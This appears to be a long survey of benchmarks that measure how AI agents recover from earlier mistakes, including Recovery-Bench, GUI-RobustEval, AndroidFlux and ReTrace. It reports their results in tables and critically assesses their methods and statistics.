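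The better graders usually recognised that the agent had adopted the fault, but identified the step where it did so only about half the time. Distinguishing run A from run B requires knowing that step. The database rules never identified it exactly, although they came within one step in 51% of cases. They detect the strange value, not the agent's reliance on it, which comes slightly earlier or later.

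The last column shows a more basic problem with the language model given the description, which is that much of its apparent ability to judge the agent is an ability to detect the fault. It flagged 83% of the runs in which the agent adopted the fault, but also 50% of those in which the agent resisted it (counting runs without a verdict as unflagged). It flagged only 5 of 40 clean runs. Its discrimination is therefore about 0.70 when the comparison is with clean runs, but about 0.33 when it is with runs in which the agent resisted the fault.

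The errors also favour agents that don't check. The adapted AgentRx recognised adoption in 93% of runs with early evidence and 90% with late evidence, but in only 9% of the small group with none. A grader that reads only the trajectory has little evidence that the value is false if nothing in the trajectory contradicts it. With this grader, an agent like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which never looked at the reservation, could seem more reliable than one that looked too late.

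The task is clear enough for people to agree on. Before any discussion, the three reviewers agreed on adoption with a kappa of 0.97, and they chose the same step for the first faulty reliance in 84 of the 86 runs where all three located one. SSCBench's software first extracts every possible use of the fact and then classifies each one. It matched the final labels for adoption in 111 of 120 runs and found the exact step in 75 of the 79 runs where both it and the reviewers located one. Breaking the judgement into smaller parts seems to work better than asking for a verdict on the whole trajectory.

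Judges also agree well with people on narrow questions, as in two studies where the judge did not have to work out what the agent had already seen. Yang and colleagues asked only whether the final answer contained the false content, and their judge matched the majority of human labels in 98.5% of 200 cases. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a judge checked whether an agent's first thought after taking over a task showed awareness of an error, and it agreed with people at least 96% of the time.

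## Continuing a task that another agent has already failed

Recovery-Bench lets a weaker agent fail a task by itself, rather than planting an error, and then gives its unfinished work to the agent being tested. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* announced it in August 2025, and Tan, Lin and colleagues presented the paper *Recovery-Bench* that December at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Letta sells software that gives agents a long-term memory, so it has a commercial interest in how agents handle past experience.

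### From a failed run to a test

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long technical tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. A small model, gpt-4o-mini, first attempts the tasks in a clean environment, and Letta keeps only the runs that fail. For each failed run, the harness recreates the environment that gpt-4o-mini left behind and gives a second agent the record of gpt-4o-mini's actions. The second agent then tries to complete the original task. Letta tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1.

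Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts log files by date. The first agent might have written a function that confuses days with months, then changed a configuration file while looking for the problem. The second agent inherits both changes, along with a record of the first agent debugging the wrong file. It can repair the function and restore the configuration, or delete everything and start again. Either approach passes if the task ends in the right state.

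Every model starts from the same mistakes, which a weaker model made while attempting the task. However, a stronger model might not have made those mistakes. The tester also knows only that the run failed, not which step caused the failure, whereas Kraishan's wrapper controls exactly which value is wrong and when.

### The change in ranking

| | Fresh start | After gpt-4o-mini's failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
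| Average of the five models | 26.3% | 11.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8%, first place | third place |
| GPT-5 | 20.2%, fourth place | first place |
| o4-mini | last place | ahead of GPT-4.1 |

(GPT-5's fourth place when fresh follows from the average and the other scores.)

The average score fell by 57% in relative terms. Since the five recovery scores average 11.2%, the model in third place scored at most 18.7% and the model in first place at least 11.2%. Claude 4 Sonnet therefore lost at least 16 points, and GPT-5 lost at most 9. Letta concludes that recovery "is not correlated with raw problem-solving strength".

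Five models are too few to show this. The places Letta reports imply a rank correlation between −0.6 and 0.1, depending on where Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 placed. But with five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the two rankings would be statistically significant in the usual two-sided test. A weak correlation among these five is compatible with a strong one among models in general.

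The announcement also omits the number of tasks, the number of runs and any error bars. With 100 tasks and one independent run each, the 95% interval for a change in the gap between two such models would be about ±16 points. Claude 4 Sonnet led GPT-5 by 14.6 points from a fresh start but trailed it in recovery, so the gap changed by more than 14.6 points. The change could be real, but a result of this size would need repeating.

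GPT-5's fresh score is also surprisingly low, since it put the model behind its predecessor GPT-4.1. *Recovery-Bench* notes in its workshop abstract that GPT-5 "underperforms in our clean settings". For comparison, *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the smaller GPT-5 mini at 38.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, although the tasks differ and the harness may too. If something in Letta's set-up, such as an unfamiliar command format, held GPT-5 back at a fresh start, a record of earlier commands might even have helped it. Its rise in the ranking would then be weak evidence about its ability to recover.

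### Whether the recovery tasks were harder

Keeping only the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed removes the easiest ones. Letta compares its recovery scores with "the original Terminal-Bench setting", which suggests that the scores for fresh starts cover the full benchmark, but Letta doesn't confirm this in the announcement. If they do, some of the fall from 26.3% to 11.2% is due to harder tasks rather than the failed attempts.

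This selection effect probably explains only a small part of the drop. If gpt-4o-mini solved 5% of the tasks and all five stronger models solved those too, their average on the remaining tasks, from a fresh start, would be (26.3 − 5) ÷ 0.95 = 22.4%. Selection alone would lower the average to 11.2% only if gpt-4o-mini had solved about 17% of the tasks. That seems unlikely, since Letta chose the model because it was weak, and GPT-5 solved only 20.2%.

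Selection is an even less plausible reason for the change at the top of the ranking. Removing tasks that both GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet can solve lowers both scores but doesn't change the gap between them. Letta could have closed that gap only by removing tasks that gpt-4o-mini and Claude solved and GPT-5 did not, and those tasks would have to make up at least 14.6% of the benchmark. The harder tasks therefore weaken the 57% figure somewhat, but if the new ranking doesn't reflect a real difference in recovery, chance and problems with the set-up explain it better than selection does.

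### The effect of seeing the full history

Letta also varied how much the second agent learned about the failed attempt:

- Environment only: the agent works in the altered environment and receives no account of what happened.
- Environment and summary: it also receives a summary of the earlier actions.
- Environment and full history: it receives the actions themselves.

Agents scored clearly below the fresh scores with the environment alone, lower with the summary, and lowest with the full history. If all three conditions use the same failed runs, harder tasks can't explain this order. The order is also surprising because the history shows which files the first agent changed and which approaches it tried. An agent repairing the configuration file in the example above would benefit from knowing that someone had edited it.

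Letta uses the term context pollution for leftovers of a failure that distract or mislead the next agent. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals makes this plausible, but they compared histories of equal length. Letta didn't include an equally long record of correct work, so the full history might do harm because it contains mistakes, because it is long, or because it commits the agent to a poor approach. Letta also doesn't specify in its announcement whether the record appears as the agent's own earlier turns or as an account of another agent's work, a difference that had a large effect in Tsui's tests.

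*ContinuityBench*, a later framework for interrupted tasks, stops a run at a chosen point and lets an agent resume from the same environment with no account of the earlier work, with a structured summary, or with the summary and the full action history. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, average success fell from 41.7% in uninterrupted runs to 28.0% in interrupted ones. The runs were interrupted before they could fail, so a handover can lower success even when the first agent has made no serious mistake. Handovers may also cause some of the loss in Recovery-Bench.

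The summary did better than the full history in 11 of the 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. If the two were equally good, the summary would still do better in at least 11 about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that more history isn't always better, but not Letta's stronger finding that the full history is the worst option.

How the handed-over information is organised may matter more than how much there is. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a structured description of the task's state helped most of the six receiving models continue the work. So a summary that lists changed files and open problems could help even in cases where a looser summary does harm.

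### Evidence for a separate ability

Calling two abilities "orthogonal" is a much stronger claim than calling them "distinct". Two abilities are distinct if one doesn't fully determine the other, whereas orthogonal abilities are unrelated. Better evidence than Letta's ranking supports the claim that the abilities are distinct.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) withheld confirmation of a completed action. Agents recovered in 46.7% of cases, although they completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. This shows that being able to do a task doesn't guarantee recovery. But recovery isn't necessarily a separate ability, because a fault can make the same task harder.

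*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained copies of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on either successful runs or recoveries from failed ones. The two training sets came from the same computer workflows and contained the same amount of text.

| Training | Recovery score on the model's own failures | Success from a clean start, best of three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.9% | – |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
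| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

Training on recoveries improved the model's ability to recover far more than training on successful runs did, so recovery must depend on more than knowing how to do the tasks. But training on recoveries also gave the model the higher score from a clean start, so the ability to recover and the ability to do the tasks are probably related.

Xie and colleagues found a similar link with a method close to Recovery-Bench's construction. They saved the environments and histories from terminal tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had failed, then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, finish the work. The stronger model was told only that the attempt had failed and had to find the reason itself. They trained the smaller model on the successful repairs, then had it practise recovering from new failures of its own. It made 16 attempts from each failed state, and the training favoured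 the attempts that passed.

When starting tasks fresh, the trained model scored 34.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 20.2%. (The match with GPT-5's and Claude 4 Sonnet's figures in Letta's test is a coincidence.) The trained model also recovered more often in all five categories of error than a model trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning. The training also included imitating a stronger model and practice on ordinary tasks, which probably account for part of the improvement in the fresh-start score.

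One would expect the two abilities to be linked in long tasks. An agent that starts in a clean environment soon makes its own mistakes, so its fresh score already depends partly on how well it repairs them. Recovery-Bench also requires an agent to understand another agent's mistakes, and its recovery score still depends on whether it can do the task at all.

### Where the ranking stands now

Letta's Recovery-Bench ranking covers five models from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no official update. The company's public leaderboard, last updated on 17 February 2026, includes rankings for *Context-Bench* and the use of skills, but not for Recovery-Bench. From a fresh start, the best of the five models solved 34.8% of the tasks in 2025, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 74.6% in May 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later set of tasks. Terminal-Bench's developers have since released a harder version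 because models had saturated many of the earlier tasks.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, reused the Recovery-Bench method with newer models. They took 12 failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and gave three GPT-5.6 models three actions: retry, verify the current result, or replace the agent. Each model tried each action eight times from every starting point, for a total of 864 runs. Xu and colleagues used half the runs to choose the best action and the other half to measure its success. The table shows the results when they based each choice on one run per action, next to the models' scores on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

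| Model | Success after a failed run | Interval | Terminal-Bench 3.0 from a fresh start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 0–19.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% | 0.7–9.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.4% | 0–3.5% | 14.3% |

Here the models rank in the same order on recovery as they do from a fresh start, unlike in Letta's results. But the test used only 12 starting points and three models from one family, and the intervals overlap. Its evidence for a close link between recovery and fresh-start performance is therefore no stronger than the evidence against one from Letta's five models.

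The low scores also don't show that newer models have become worse at recovery. In 487 of the 864 runs, the model failed to follow the test's protocol, so most runs never reached the program that checks the task. Of the 364 that did, 46 (12.6%) earned at least some credit. A recovery test can therefore measure mostly whether a model can work within the harness.

Xu and colleagues also show why a ranking of actions should be reported with their success rates. Two actions that succeed 90% and 80% of the time produce the same pattern of winners and ties as two that succeed 20% and 10% of the time. Repeated tests also agree perfectly when every action fails, because all the actions tie. For Luna, two single-run comparisons agreed on the best actions 85.4% of the time, and every time they agreed, all the actions had failed.

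The newer benchmark in *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) addresses several of Recovery-Bench's weaknesses. The researchers collected 4,568 attempts by ten open models at tasks involving customer service, tool use and personal apps. They stopped the record right after a selected error instead of waiting for the whole run to fail, and chose 129 starting points where their checks found exactly one unresolved error. Twelve models then continued from these points, mostly with another model's history.

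The agents always received the history, but varying amounts of help with the error. Without help, the best model fully recovered in 16% of its runs. With a description of the error and guidance on repairing it, the best result was 27%. These rates include 15 of the 129 starting points where Dokme and colleagues identified errors that are impossible to undo. On the tool-use tasks, telling agents that an error had occurred, or even where, made almost no difference. For errors in those tasks that had a known fix, repair guidance raised corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, though only 37 of those runs also met every other requirement for a full recovery.

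Dokme and colleagues also scored correcting the error separately from completing the task, which Recovery-Bench doesn't do. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that completed the task left the original error in place, and some of these left a duplicate payment. Conversely, in the customer-service tasks, Llama-3.3-70B with repair guidance corrected 10 of 18 fixable errors but never fully recovered, while GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered 13 times.

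## Replaying real mistakes of computer-use agents

Recovery-Bench has a second agent continue from a whole failed run, so the tester doesn't know which step went wrong or how long ago. GUI-RobustEval, the benchmark in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, also uses real agent mistakes, but human experts first find the step that caused each failure. A second agent can then take over a chosen number of steps after the mistake.

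The agents in this test operate a desktop computer by viewing screenshots and responding with mouse clicks and keystrokes. Many other robustness tests for computer-use agents disturb the environment instead of replaying the agent's mistakes. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao, Bin and colleagues, 2026), for example, interrupts tasks in Android apps with permission dialogs, battery warnings and update prompts. An agent can usually dismiss a battery warning and carry on, but its own mistake stays in the files and settings until something undoes it.

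### From a failed run to a test case

The researchers, all at Alibaba Cloud, collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. One task is to record processor statistics for 30 seconds and save them to a file on the desktop. The agent opens a terminal and types the right command, but gives the file's name without its folder, so the file ends up in the home folder instead of on the desktop, and no error message appears.

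For each failed run, experts found the root-cause step and assigned it one or more of 11 error types. They also repaired any unrelated mistakes before that step, so that only one known mistake led to the failure. This work cost $300 in total, or about 20 cents per failed run, so the experts probably couldn't study each run for long.

To create a test case, the harness starts from a saved snapshot of the computer and replays the correct steps, the mistake and the next *d* steps. The error depth, *d*, is 0, 1, 3 or 5. In the example, the faulty command is in the terminal at depth 0 but hasn't run, so the agent only has to edit the line. At depth 1, the command has run, so the agent has to move the file.

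The tested agent then takes over with a history of the earlier steps. Agents record their actions differently, so the researchers store each step as a short summary with executable code and convert it to the tested agent's format. This conversion may suit some agents better than others, which would affect comparisons between agents more than comparisons between depths for the same agent.

The benchmark has 1,216 cases, which corresponds to 304 failed runs if each appears at all four depths. It has two measures:

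Error-Awareness Rate = (cases in which the agent recognises the error right after taking over) ÷ (all cases)

Post-Error Success Rate = (cases in which the agent completes the original task) ÷ (all cases)

A model judges whether the agent is aware of the error from the agent's first thought, so an agent that notices the error two steps later counts as unaware. A run can have at most 50 steps, including the replayed ones, so an agent at depth 5 has slightly fewer steps left than one at depth 0.

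### Success falls as the mistake gets older

The table shows results for eight of the tested agents, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Success at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
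| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| UI-TARS1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| RoTS-7B | 43.5% | 36.6% | 30.1% | 26.7% | 51.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |

Every agent did worse at depth 5 than at depth 0. GPT 5.1 lost 52% of its initial success rate, Qwen3-VL-Plus 39% and RoTS-32B 33%.

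It isn't clear what the score at depth 0 measures. The construction described above includes the mistake at depth 0, but the paper's experiments section describes depth 0 as a correct history only. If the second description is right, the drop from depth 0 to depth 1 is the effect of the mistake itself. Under either description, scores fell further from depth 1 to depth 5, from 46.1% to 33.5% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and from 16.5% to 11.2% for GPT 5.1.

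*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* suggests two reasons for the decline. First, each further step based on a mistake can take the computer further from the goal, leaving more to undo. Second, the agent may be misled by a history containing several steps in which it treated the mistake as correct. Letta's results and those of Sinha and colleagues make the second reason plausible. But greater depth changes both the computer's state and the history, so GUI-RobustEval can't show how much each contributes. A version that kept the computer's state but removed the later steps from the history could separate the two effects.

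GPT 5.1 recognised the error about equally often with and without Jedi-7B, a small model that turns GPT 5.1's instructions into exact screen positions, but its success rate was more than twice as high with Jedi-7B at every depth. GPT 5.1 alone probably failed many cases because it couldn't click accurately, which would also lower its success rate on tasks without a mistake.

The researchers call awareness a prerequisite for recovery, but their results contradict this, at least for awareness as they measure it. GUI-Owl-7B recognised the error in 5.9% of cases but completed the task more often than that at every depth. Some agents must therefore recover without mentioning the error in their first thought, either because they notice it later or because their next steps happen to repair it.

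An agent may also be unable to recognise the mistake yet. The researchers define the error horizon as the smallest number of steps after a mistake before anyone could identify it. If a wrong setting only shows its effect three steps later, an agent that takes over at depth 1 has no more evidence than the agents in SSCBench that never saw the unchanged booking. Qwen3-VL-Plus had an awareness rate of 65.4%, but in some of the other 34.6% of cases the error may not have been visible yet.

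Alibaba Cloud developed both the Qwen-VL models and RoTS, as the paper discloses. Qwen3-VL-Plus is also the judge of awareness, and it has the highest awareness rate in the test. In a check of 200 samples, its judgments matched human judgments about equally often for its own answers and for those of two other agents, so there is no sign of bias towards its own answers. An independent judge would still have been a better choice.

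### Wrong clicks and wrong plans

The next table gives the average success rate of five agents for each type of mistake. The counts add up to more than 304 because a mistake can belong to several types.

| Type of error | Example or meaning | Count | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing error | Wrong text, often in the wrong place | 21 | 45.4% |
| Incorrect interface element | The wrong one of two similar buttons | 64 | 43.1% |
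| Ineffective action | An action that changes nothing | 68 | 42.6% |
| Grounding failure | A click that misses its target | 105 | 35.2% |
| Missing step | Exporting a file without naming it | 67 | 28.6% |
| Incorrect tool use | An unsupported shortcut or command | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lack of knowledge | A poor strategy for the application | 31 | 22.9% |
| Incorrect parameter | A wrong font size or file path | 36 | 22.8% |
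| Misunderstood objective | Working towards a different goal | 23 | 16.7% |
| Wrong target | Editing the wrong file or column | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failure to stop | Continuing after the task is complete | 13 | 11.1% |

After a misplaced click, the next screenshot often shows that the expected window didn't open. The agent's plan is still right, so it can click again. After a planning error, though, each step may work as intended. An agent that formats the wrong column sees the formatting it expected, so it has to compare the result with the original request to notice the problem. It must then work out which steps to undo and make a new plan.

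In one case, an agent had to stop a website from opening when the browser started. It changed the right setting but didn't stop there. When OpenCUA took over, it continued what the agent had been doing and removed Bing from the list of search engines. RoTS returned to the startup settings, confirmed that the website was gone and recognised that the task was complete.

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in mistakes that agents made on Android phones. It distinguishes execution errors, such as entering 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35, from direction errors, such as moving a calendar on to November when the required date in October is already visible. A third type, stagnation, is repeating actions that have already failed. For three of the six agents that made these mistakes, 41% to 45% were execution errors. General-purpose models recovered from 35% to 61% of the mistakes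 by these three agents, but from only 10% to 29% of the mistakes by the other three, which made fewer execution errors. However, each agent contributed only 9 to 17 mistakes to this comparison, and some may have made theirs on easier tasks.

### Mistakes in existing training data

The Alibaba researchers also compared the 1,500 failed runs with three datasets used to train computer-use agents. AgentTrek and AgentNet contain demonstrations, and GUI-Reflection contains artificially added mistakes with corrections. The researchers report a coverage mismatch, because the datasets contain mostly simple execution errors and errors typical of people, while agents' real failures often combine a misread screen with a bad plan. They also report a horizon mismatch, because most errors in the datasets are visible immediately, while real ones may become visible only after several steps.

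The evidence for the coverage mismatch is a plot in which a model's labels for the errors form different clusters. Such a plot can show that two collections differ, but not by how much. The evidence for the horizon mismatch is better because it measures the delay directly. Experienced annotators marked the earliest step at which each mistake in 300 failed runs became identifiable, and did the same for the datasets.

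RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis) produces training data that matches real mistakes more closely. Three agents attempt 20,000 tasks, none of which appear in the tests. Each agent starts a task four times, and the runs form a tree because later runs can branch off from earlier ones. RoTS then extends the tree for 32 rounds in two ways.

On successful runs, it looks for fragile states, where the agent is likely to choose a wrong next action. It gives each state a score:

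fragility = (1 − *r*) + *c* × √(ln(*V*ₚ + 1) ÷ (*V* + 1))

Here *r* is the share of the agent's proposed next actions that a critic model rates as correct. *V* is the number of times the method has branched from this state, *V*ₚ is the same number for the state before it, and *c* is 0.25. The first term raises the score of states where the agent often errs, and the second raises the score of states the method has rarely branched from. The agent continues from the state with the highest score and often makes a new mistake.

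When a run fails, a second model compares it with neighbouring branches, locates the likely mistake and writes advice, for example to restore a language that the agent removed without being asked. Another model follows this advice from the faulty state. The training data include the correction but not the advice, so the trained model has to learn to find the correction by itself. It learns to imitate only the correct steps, with the mistakes kept in the history as context.

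The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on 800,000 such steps, of which 10% recognise and correct an earlier error. One of these models, RoTS-32B, completed 47.4% of tasks on OSWorld, compared with 34.1% for OpenCUA-32B. It succeeded in all four runs on 33.8% of tasks, compared with 15.5% for OpenCUA-32B. The original Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 3.9% of tasks, and most of the improvement over it must come from learning to use a computer at all.

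Smaller experiments, each using 100,000 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model, isolate the effect of the corrections. Without corrections, the model completed 12.1% of the GUI-RobustEval cases, which measure success after an error, and 18.5% of ordinary OSWorld tasks. When corrections made up 10% of the training data, the rates rose to 22.1% and 21.4%. Most of the gain on GUI-RobustEval came from short recoveries, since the model still completed 20.7% of the cases when the corrections included only recoveries of at most five steps.

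The researchers also varied where the training steps came from, which tests whether the mismatch with real errors matters.

| Ordinary steps | Corrections (10%) | Awareness | Success after an error | OSWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentNet | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| AgentNet | AgentNet, of people's mistakes | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| AgentNet | RoTS, of agents' mistakes | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
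| RoTS | RoTS, of agents' mistakes | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Corrections of agents' mistakes helped much more than corrections of people's mistakes. This supports the claim of a mismatch, but the two sets of corrections differ in other ways too. Qwen3-VL-Plus produced the RoTS recoveries, rewrote the reasoning in them and selected the steps that showed reflection. Since it also judges awareness, part of the increase in awareness could reflect a writing style it recognises. Writing style can't explain the improvement on OSWorld, because a program checks the result there.

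Too many corrections can lower performance. When corrections made up 30% of the data, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, below the result with no corrections. A model can learn to detect errors that aren't there. In one OSWorld run, a shopping page had not fully loaded, and RoTS misidentified it as the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from there.

Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B in a similar way. When every training example started right after a mistake, the model recovered in 20 of 65 tasks, up from 14. From a clean start it completed 12 tasks, compared with 13 before. Training on a mix of these examples and ordinary data gave 17 recoveries and 18 successes from a clean start. They conclude that training only on failures can over-specialise a model, but two runs that differed only in random seed varied by two to four tasks, so the drop from 13 to 12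 is not evidence of over-specialisation.

### Going back or supplying the next action

GUI-RobustEval varies how long ago a mistake happened. AndroidFlux has agents take over just before or just after the mistake. Lim and colleagues used it to compare two kinds of help, rewinding and injection. Rewinding returns the phone to its state just before the mistake so the agent can retry the step. Injection leaves the mistake in place but supplies one correct recovery action, and the agent then continues alone.

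The comparison uses 312 episodes on 104 tasks, with mistakes made by 21 agents. Gemini Flash 3.0 located the first mistake in each run and then checked its choice. On runs that people had also labelled, 90.8% of the steps it marked were real errors. But it found only about half of all errors, so some episodes may contain an earlier mistake that it missed.

The history doesn't tell the tested agent that anything went wrong or that another agent performed the earlier steps. Lim and colleagues also removed the original agent's stated purposes, since these could pass on its faulty plan. They calculated the two gains as follows:

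gain from rewinding = success from just before the mistake − success from just after it

gain from injection = success after a correct recovery action − success after an incorrect one

The first action of a recovery attempt counts as correct if the attempt later succeeded and incorrect if it failed. The table shows the average gains for 18 agents, grouped by the number of steps before the mistake.

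| Steps before the mistake | Episodes (rewinding) | Gain from rewinding | Episodes (injection) | Gain from injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.76 points | 77 | −1.01 points |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.67 points | 64 | +7.55 points |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.41 points | 55 | +5.86 points |

Rewinding helped most after early mistakes, and injection helped only after later ones. The difference between the two gains shifted by 12.22 points from the earliest to the latest group, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 20.8. The shift went in the same direction for 17 of the 18 agents. Lim and colleagues suggest that an agent with a short history can easily retry a step, while an agent with a long one needs a specific action to recover.

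The evidence that the balance shifts is stronger than the evidence that injection is better for late mistakes, where injection leads by only 2.4 points. The shift is less certain in long tasks (runs of 17 steps or more), where it was 3.3 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +18.0.

The two gains also have different baselines, since rewinding is compared with no help and injection with an action from a failed attempt. A gain of −1 point for early mistakes therefore doesn't mean that a correct action is useless there. The agent may recover from an early mistake whichever action comes first, or the two actions may hardly differ in quality, since an attempt can succeed despite a poor first action or fail despite a good one. MobileRun, a system that adds planning and checking around Gemini Flash 3.0, succeeded in 76.0% of episodes after the supposedly correct action and in 82.2% after the incorrect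 one.

The averages also hide large differences between agents. GUI-Owl-7B succeeded in 40.4% of episodes from just before the mistake and 27.2% from just after it. Gemini Flash 3.8 succeeded in 58.3% and 61.5%, so the mistake did not measurably lower its success rate. MobileRun succeeded in 67.0% of episodes from just after the mistake, compared with 39.7% for Gemini Flash 3.0 in a simpler harness, which shows how much the surrounding software can matter.

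In this experiment, the researchers already know where the mistake is and can restore the phone by replaying earlier actions. A deployed system would have to find the mistake, and for injection it would also need a source of correct actions. Lim and colleagues tested whether reward models, which score possible actions, could provide them. They gave the models 100 pairs of actions, each pair proposed in the same situation. They had 12 agents continue from both actions and counted the one that led to more successes as better. Two reward models trained to tell correct actions from artificially altered ones picked the better action in 49 and 52 of the pairs, about as often as guessing would, although they were right over 90% of the time on a test built from such alterations. The best agent picked the better action in 60 pairs, when the action it considered more likely was taken as its choice.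 Some pairs may have no clear answer, since in half of them the better action led to only two more successes among the 12 agents.

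## Restoring an earlier state of the computer

In the AndroidFlux experiment, the researchers returned the phone to its earlier state themselves. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this without help, using a procedure called ReTrace. GUI-RobustEval measures whether an agent finishes the task after a real mistake, and UndoBench (Sah and colleagues) scores whether a workflow ends correctly after a lost confirmation, so neither tests restoration.

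Other ways of restoring an earlier state have limits. A test harness can reset a virtual machine and replay the earlier actions, but replaying takes longer the further the task has progressed, and nobody can reset a company's live website for one agent. A browser's back button only works on web pages, and 87% of the tasks in OSWorld and 79% of those in WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, don't take place on the web.

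### Why a matching screenshot is not enough

Comparing a screenshot of the restored computer with one taken earlier is the simplest test, but it can miss changes that don't appear on the screen. For example, an agent might open a terminal, change a line in a hidden configuration file and close the terminal. The screen would look the same as before, but any program that reads the file might behave differently.

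Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found a real case of this in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. If an agent commits (saves a version) in the middle of a merge, the documented command for undoing the commit doesn't restore everything Git had recorded about the unfinished merge.

*OS-Wizard* (2026) describes a system that explores software to collect training data and uses visual similarity to check restored states. The risk is smaller there because the system loads a saved snapshot of the machine and replays only the actions that came after it. An agent that works its way back with a mouse and keyboard has no snapshot to restore the hidden files.

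Bang and colleagues therefore judge a restored state by what happens next. Under their criterion, transition-consistent recovery, the same actions must have the same results from the restored state as from the original one. Let *s*ₜ be the state after the error and *s*ₜ₋d the target, which is *d* steps earlier. The agent tries to return to the target and reaches the state *f*(*s*ₜ). If *T* gives the state that follows an action, and *a*ₜ₋d is the action that originally followed the target, recovery succeeds when

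*T*(*f*(*s*ₜ), *a*ₜ₋d) = *s*ₜ₋d₊₁

Checking every intermediate state this way would require a separate program for each. ReTrace instead replays the remaining actions of the original run and uses the benchmark's own program to check the final result. The state counts as restored if the task succeeds and the screenshot has a similarity of at least 0.99 to the target's, where identical images score 1.

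This practical test is weaker than the definition because it catches a hidden change only if the change affects something the benchmark checks. If the altered configuration file belongs to a program that the task never uses, the replay still succeeds and nobody notices the damage.

### From a successful run to a test case

In the first stage, each of five agents attempts the benchmark tasks, and the researchers keep the successful runs. They replay each run's actions three times and discard the run unless all three replays succeed. The replay repeats the same clicks and keystrokes whatever is on the screen, without using a model.

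Replaying recorded actions can restore an earlier state because the benchmark starts every attempt from the same state. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) found that a script that replays recorded actions without using any information from the screen can outperform frontier models on prominent benchmarks. They treat this repeatability as a flaw in the benchmarks, but ReTrace depends on it.

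In the second stage, the software replays a run up to a chosen step, and the computer's state at that step becomes the target. The researchers then instruct the same model to take an action unrelated to the task. It takes one such step in the short tests and up to five in the long ones. GPT-5.4 gets two steps in the short tests because it tends to use the first to take a screenshot. The researchers keep a case only if the benchmark's program marks the task as failed. Unfinished tasks usually fail this check, so a failure doesn't show that the unrelated actions did any damage.

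They also discard short cases in which the screen after the detour looks too similar to the target. This removes errors with no visible trace, such as a change only to a hidden file. The final set can therefore contain hidden changes only if they come with visible ones, or if the agent causes them while trying to return.

In the third stage, the agent has a limited number of steps to return to the target, and the software then replays the rest of the original run. One task is to change a document's font to Times New Roman. Suppose the font list is open at the target, and the detour opens a terminal on top of it. The agent has to close the terminal and leave the list open, because the next recorded action scrolls through it.

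### Carrying on and being told to go back

Bang and colleagues compare implicit and explicit recovery. In implicit recovery, the agent keeps its ordinary instructions and carries on from the off-course state. In explicit recovery, it receives a screenshot of the target state and instructions to return to it. The table shows how often agents restored the target state under implicit recovery on OSWorld, averaged over three sets of cases.

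| Agent | At most 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4-CUA | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In the main experiments, EvoCUA-32B restored the target in fewer than 1% of cases on average. Yet *EvoCUA* (2026) reports that the agent completes 56.7% of ordinary OSWorld tasks.

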